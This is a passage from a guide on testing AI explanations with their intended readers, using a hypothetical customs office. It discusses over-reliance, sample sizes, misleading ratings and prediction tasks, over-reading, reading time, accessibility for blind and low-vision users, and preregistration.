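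| Programmer: what exactly does this short program do? | Source code | Weak. The code is exact, but researchers have no good measure of how understandable it is. |
| Visitor watching a robot: what is it trying to do? | A live display that labels its current goal | Moderate. Two experiments found more accurate descriptions, though a printed list of goals might also have helped. |
| Engineer: why did an AI agent take this step? | A log grouped by goal, with details on request | Weak. The approach worked for short rule-based traces, but an agent's stated goals may not be what drove its choices. |
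| Researcher: what does this unit in a network respond to? | Photographs that strongly activate it | Moderate. People predicted the unit's response better from photographs than from synthetic pictures. |

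## Testing a presentation with its readers

The evidence for choosing one form of explanation over another is moderate at best, so an organisation should test an explanation on its intended readers before using it. The test should show whether those readers make better decisions with the explanation than without it.

### Setting up the comparison

A test needs a particular reader and a particular decision, because "Do people understand the chart?" is too vague. Suppose the customs office wants to show its officers the network's advice on each parcel, with the reasons in either a paragraph or a bar chart. The office can test whether officers open the right parcels with each format, using parcels whose contents it already knows.

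The paragraph and the chart should present the same facts. The office can list those facts, make both versions from the list, and have a colleague check each version against it.

Researchers should randomly assign officers to versions. If every officer sees both, half should start with the paragraph and half with the chart, and each parcel should appear equally often with each version. Otherwise the chart might get better results only because it was shown with easier parcels.

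The test also needs one group of officers who see the advice without reasons and, if possible, another who decide without any help. In an experiment reported in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020), people judged from photographs of meals whether fat made up more than a certain percentage of the nutrients. They were right 46% of the time on their own, 68% with an AI's advice, and 74% with advice and an explanation. Without the advice-only group, the explanation might seem to have added 28 percentage points, but 22 of those came from the advice alone. The AI was right 75% of the time, so people with explanations did about as well as if they had accepted all its advice.

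The test must include some wrong advice, or it cannot measure over-reliance. The office should use the network's real mistakes, with the explanations that accompany them, because invented mistakes may be easier or harder to spot than real ones.

### Two forms with the same accuracy

Suppose officers judge 100 parcels with each version, and the network gives the right advice on 70 of them. Officers can only open a parcel or let it through, so they decide correctly whenever they reject wrong advice.

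| | Form A (paragraph) | Form B (bar chart) |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 66 of 70 | 57 of 70 |
| Wrong advice accepted | 18 of 30 | 9 of 30 |
| Correct decisions | 66 + 12 = 78 | 57 + 21 = 78 |
| Over-reliance | 60% | 30% |
| Under-reliance | 6% | 19% |

Both forms give 78% accuracy, but officers accept wrong advice twice as often with form A. The two forms are equally accurate only because the network is right 70% of the time. If officers kept accepting right and wrong advice at the same rates, a better or worse network would separate them:

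| Network is right | Accuracy with form A | Accuracy with form B |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of the time | 67% | 76% |
| 70% of the time | 78% | 78% |
| 90% of the time | 89% | 80% |

For example, form A's figure in the last row is 0.9 × 66/70 + 0.1 × 12/30 = 0.89. Officers would do slightly better by accepting everything, since they would be right 90% of the time.

However, the rates might change, because officers who rarely catch the network making a mistake may stop checking. A test should therefore include errors about as often as officers will meet them at work, even though measuring over-reliance then takes more parcels.

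Accuracy also gives all mistakes equal weight. Suppose the network's wrong advice is always to let through a parcel of forbidden goods, and officers open a harmless parcel whenever they reject right advice. With form A, they miss 18 forbidden parcels and open 4 harmless ones. With form B, they miss 9 and open 13. If missing a forbidden parcel is five times as bad as opening a harmless one, the mistakes total 18 × 5 + 4 = 94 points with form A and 9 × 5 + 13 = 58 with form B. If the network were right 90% of the time, form B would still be slightly better, with about 32 points to form A's 35.

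### How many readers to recruit

A test of this size would measure the difference in over-reliance only roughly. With 30 answers to wrong advice for each form, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 6 to 54 percentage points, even if every answer comes from a different officer.

The office would need about 385 answers to wrong advice for each form to have an 80% chance of detecting a smaller difference, such as 60% against 50%. If each officer judges 20 parcels, six of them with wrong advice, it would need about 64 officers per form.

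The required number is higher because answers from the same officer tend to be alike. A common correction multiplies the sample by 1 + (answers per person − 1) × the correlation between one person's answers. With six answers per officer and a correlation of 0.1, the multiplier is 1 + 5 × 0.1 = 1.5, so the office would need 96 officers per form. It can estimate these figures in a small pilot study, as Kayser and colleagues did before their X-ray experiment.

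### Why ratings and prediction tasks can mislead

Asking officers which form they prefer, or having them predict the network's answers, would be cheaper than having them make real decisions. Buçinca and colleagues tested both cheaper methods with two kinds of explanation. One showed four meals that the AI classed as similar, and the other listed the main ingredients it had recognised. In one experiment, 183 people predicted the AI's decision. In another, 65 people saw the AI's advice and explanations, then made their own decisions.

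| | Predicting the AI's decision | Making their own decision |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred explanation | Similar meals (62%) | Ingredients (63%) |
| More trusted explanation | Similar meals (58%) | Ingredients (65%) |
| Overall accuracy | 64% with both | No significant difference |
| Accuracy when the AI made an error | 40% with similar meals, 41% with ingredients | 63% with similar meals, 48% with ingredients |

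People's preferences reversed when the task changed. In the real decisions, they preferred the list of ingredients, even though they accepted more wrong advice when they used it. The prediction task did not show this difference. The researchers repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

The likely reason is that people have to pay attention to an explanation to predict an AI's decision from it, but can make their own decision without reading it. In a third study, 11 people made real decisions while thinking aloud, and eight of them preferred the similar meals, as most people had in the prediction task. Thinking aloud may therefore make people more careful than they would be at work.

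Prediction is a fair test when it is part of the reader's job, as it is for an engineer who needs to know how a model will treat new cases. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, designed a test of this kind:

1. People study 16 examples with the model's outputs.
2. They predict its outputs for new cases.
3. They study the same 16 examples again, this time with explanations.
4. They predict the outputs for the new cases again.

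The new cases have no explanations, because an explanation can reveal the output. The model is wrong on half of them, so people can't do well by working out the true answer. They must answer every case, because otherwise they could skip those where the explanation didn't help. The test has a weakness, since people may improve simply because they study the examples twice. A group that saw the examples twice without explanations would show how large this effect is.

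In a second test, people saw a case with the model's output and predicted what the model would do if some details changed. Across both tests, 32 students tried five kinds of explanation. When the results were split by data type, the only clear improvement came from LIME explanations of tabular data, which raised the accuracy of the students' predictions by 11 percentage points, with a confidence interval from about 2 to 20.

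The students also rated how well each explanation showed the reasons for the model's output, on a scale from 1 to 7. These ratings were a poor guide to the accuracy of the students' predictions. For film reviews, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points, and the result for tables was similar. A combination of several explanations got some of the highest ratings but did not clearly improve predictions.

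### Testing what people wrongly infer

Questions with right answers are better than ratings, but they usually cover only what the explanation contains. People can answer them all correctly and still draw a conclusion that the explanation doesn't support.

Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, tested whether people read more into an explanation than it supports. They showed 200 people four explanations of models that estimated the risk of a disease. For each explanation, people marked two statements as "true", "false" or "cannot infer". The explanation gave enough information to judge only one of the two.

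One explanation was a bar chart of how much each fact mattered to the model overall. People could use it to check which fact mattered most, but not whether a higher body mass index would raise the predicted risk, because the bars did not show the direction of each fact's effect.

| Explanation | Correct answers about what it showed |
|---|---|
| Map of how the prediction changes with two facts | 85% |
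| Bar chart of each fact's importance | 68% |
| Counterfactual sentence | 53% |
| The model itself, as a tree or an equation | 50% |

People did much worse on the statements that the explanations could not settle. The counterfactual had the best result, but only 39% of people who saw it correctly answered "cannot infer". With the bar chart and the model itself, people who read too much into the explanation were more confident than those who recognised its limits.

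Xuan and colleagues conclude that the explanations that are easiest to understand are also the most likely to mislead. People did over-read the two easiest, the map and the bar chart, more often than the counterfactual. But they also over-read the model itself, which was the hardest to understand, more often than the counterfactual, so making an explanation harder does not prevent over-reading. The four explanations also contained different information, so the results do not show that charts cause more over-reading than sentences.

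A designer can write this kind of question by listing what an explanation leaves out. The lender's bar chart, for example, does not show the cut-off, so a good test statement would be "The lender would have accepted the application if the applicant had missed three payments". Readers cannot tell from the chart alone whether this is true. The test should also include statements that they can judge from the chart, so that people can't score well by always answering "cannot infer".

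### Do people read the explanation?

People may barely look at an explanation during a test. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) analysed the answers of 283 people who predicted whether university students would drop out. Each participant made a first prediction, saw the AI's advice and then made a final prediction. Some saw only the advice, while others also saw how important each fact was, shown as highlights, a bar chart or text.

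In one explanation, the researchers hid an instruction to choose the wrong answer, and 87% of the people who saw that explanation did not follow the instruction. In about 45% of all cases, people spent less than five seconds on the AI's explanation.

Missing the hidden instruction does not mean that people were careless about the task. The instruction was in the easiest case, where the AI agreed with everyone's first choice, so they had little reason to read further. Across all cases, people took about half as long over their final choice when the AI agreed with them. Their accuracy rose from 65.5% before they saw the advice to 72.3% afterwards. Excluding everyone who missed the instruction would have removed many people who were doing the task properly.

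Spending more time reading did not always improve people's judgement. They took about four times as long with text as with no explanation, and about three times as long with bar charts. Both forms made them more likely to switch to the AI's answer when it disagreed with theirs. But among people with no experience of AI, 77% switched with text when the AI was right and 73% when it was wrong, so text hardly helped them tell good advice from bad.

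The form may not be the only cause of these differences, because the groups with text and bar charts took part in a later round of the study, which used a different AI.

The customs office should record how long officers spend on each explanation, and separately analyse cases where the advice contradicts what they would have done. It could identify those cases by asking officers for a first choice before they see the advice, but this may change how they respond to it. In the study, people who had spent longer on their first choice were less likely to change it. The office should ask for a first choice only if officers will also make one at work, or test the explanations both with and without that step.

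### Readers who cannot use a heat-map or a dense paragraph

Results from people who can see a chart and read a paragraph comfortably may not apply to people who can't. *Who Benefits from AI Explanations?* (Peixoto, Pandey and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 79 studies in which users evaluated explanations, and only one reported including people with a visual impairment. *The Perceptual Gap* (Choudhury, 2026) searched four major accessibility and human-computer interaction venues and found only five papers on making AI explanations accessible.

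Blind people can't see a heat-map or the photograph beneath it. They can listen to a written explanation or read it in braille, but Choudhury points out that they may have trouble checking whether it is true. For example, they can check the shape of a tin by touch, but not the colour of its label.

Peixoto and colleagues tested explanations of traffic predictions with two blind people and one person with low vision. All three said the simple versions gave them a better overall understanding than the detailed ones. They preferred paragraphs or short points to complex charts. Tables were hard to picture even when screen-reading software announced the row headings.

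For *Explainable AI for Blind and Low-Vision Users*, Sakib, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interviewed six people who use AI to identify objects and read documents. One wanted a short description first, with the option to ask for more. Participants also liked being able to question the AI's answer. Six interviews are too few to show which form works best, but they suggest testing a short spoken summary, with details on request, against a full description.

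In the interviews, people often blamed their own photograph when the AI misidentified an object. A test could look for this problem by showing people clear photographs that the AI gets wrong and asking what they think caused the mistake.

People also checked the AI in their own ways, such as scanning a barcode, taking several photographs or calling a sighted volunteer. A realistic test should allow these checks and record how long they take. It should also let people use their own equipment, since *A Survey of Accessible Explainable Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024) stresses that explanations must work with the screen readers people already have.

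None of these studies examined people who find reading difficult. Xuan and colleagues found that people with more education were better at understanding the explanations and recognising their limits, so a test on graduates could overestimate how clear a paragraph is to many of its readers. A lender could compare its usual paragraph with a single plain sentence or a recording, and ask the questions aloud so that difficulty reading them does not affect the results.

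The results for each group should be reported separately, because a good average can hide a form that some people cannot use at all.

### Deciding in advance what counts as failure

The customs office should decide before the test which results would make it reject a form. Otherwise, it could keep trying measures until one makes the form seem successful. If it made 20 independent comparisons and none of the differences were real, it would have a 64% chance of getting at least one "significant" result at the usual 5% level.

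Preregistration makes this kind of searching easier to detect, because researchers publish their hypotheses, measures, rules for excluding participants and planned analysis before they collect the data. Spillner and colleagues devised their analysis after seeing unexpected results and call it exploratory, so a new study would have to confirm their findings.

The main comparison should be with the advice alone. Suppose officers who see no reasons accept 63 of the 70 pieces of right advice and 12 of the 30 pieces of wrong advice:

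| | Correct decisions | Cost of mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Advice alone | 81 | 12 × 5 + 7 = 67 |
| Form A (paragraph) | 78 | 94 |
| Form B (bar chart) | 78 | 58 |

Officers are less accurate with either the bar chart or the paragraph than with the advice alone. But if missing forbidden goods is five times as bad as opening a harmless parcel, the chart is better than the advice alone, while the paragraph is still worse. If a test with enough officers confirmed these rates, the office should reject the paragraph and could use the chart.

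Other results should also stop the office from using a form:

- **Harmful over-reading.** Many officers draw the same false conclusion, and acting on it could do harm. A better caption might solve the problem, but the office would have to test it.
- **Exclusion.** Some of the people who need the explanation cannot use it, and no other version works for them.
- **Too much uncertainty.** The confidence interval still includes a serious increase in costly mistakes. "No significant difference" does not show that a form is safe, so the office should collect more data before using it.

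How serious an increase in over-reliance is depends on the decision. A shop that recommends films can tolerate a larger increase than a hospital can. The office should also repeat the test when it replaces the network, because the new network's mistakes may be harder for officers to notice.
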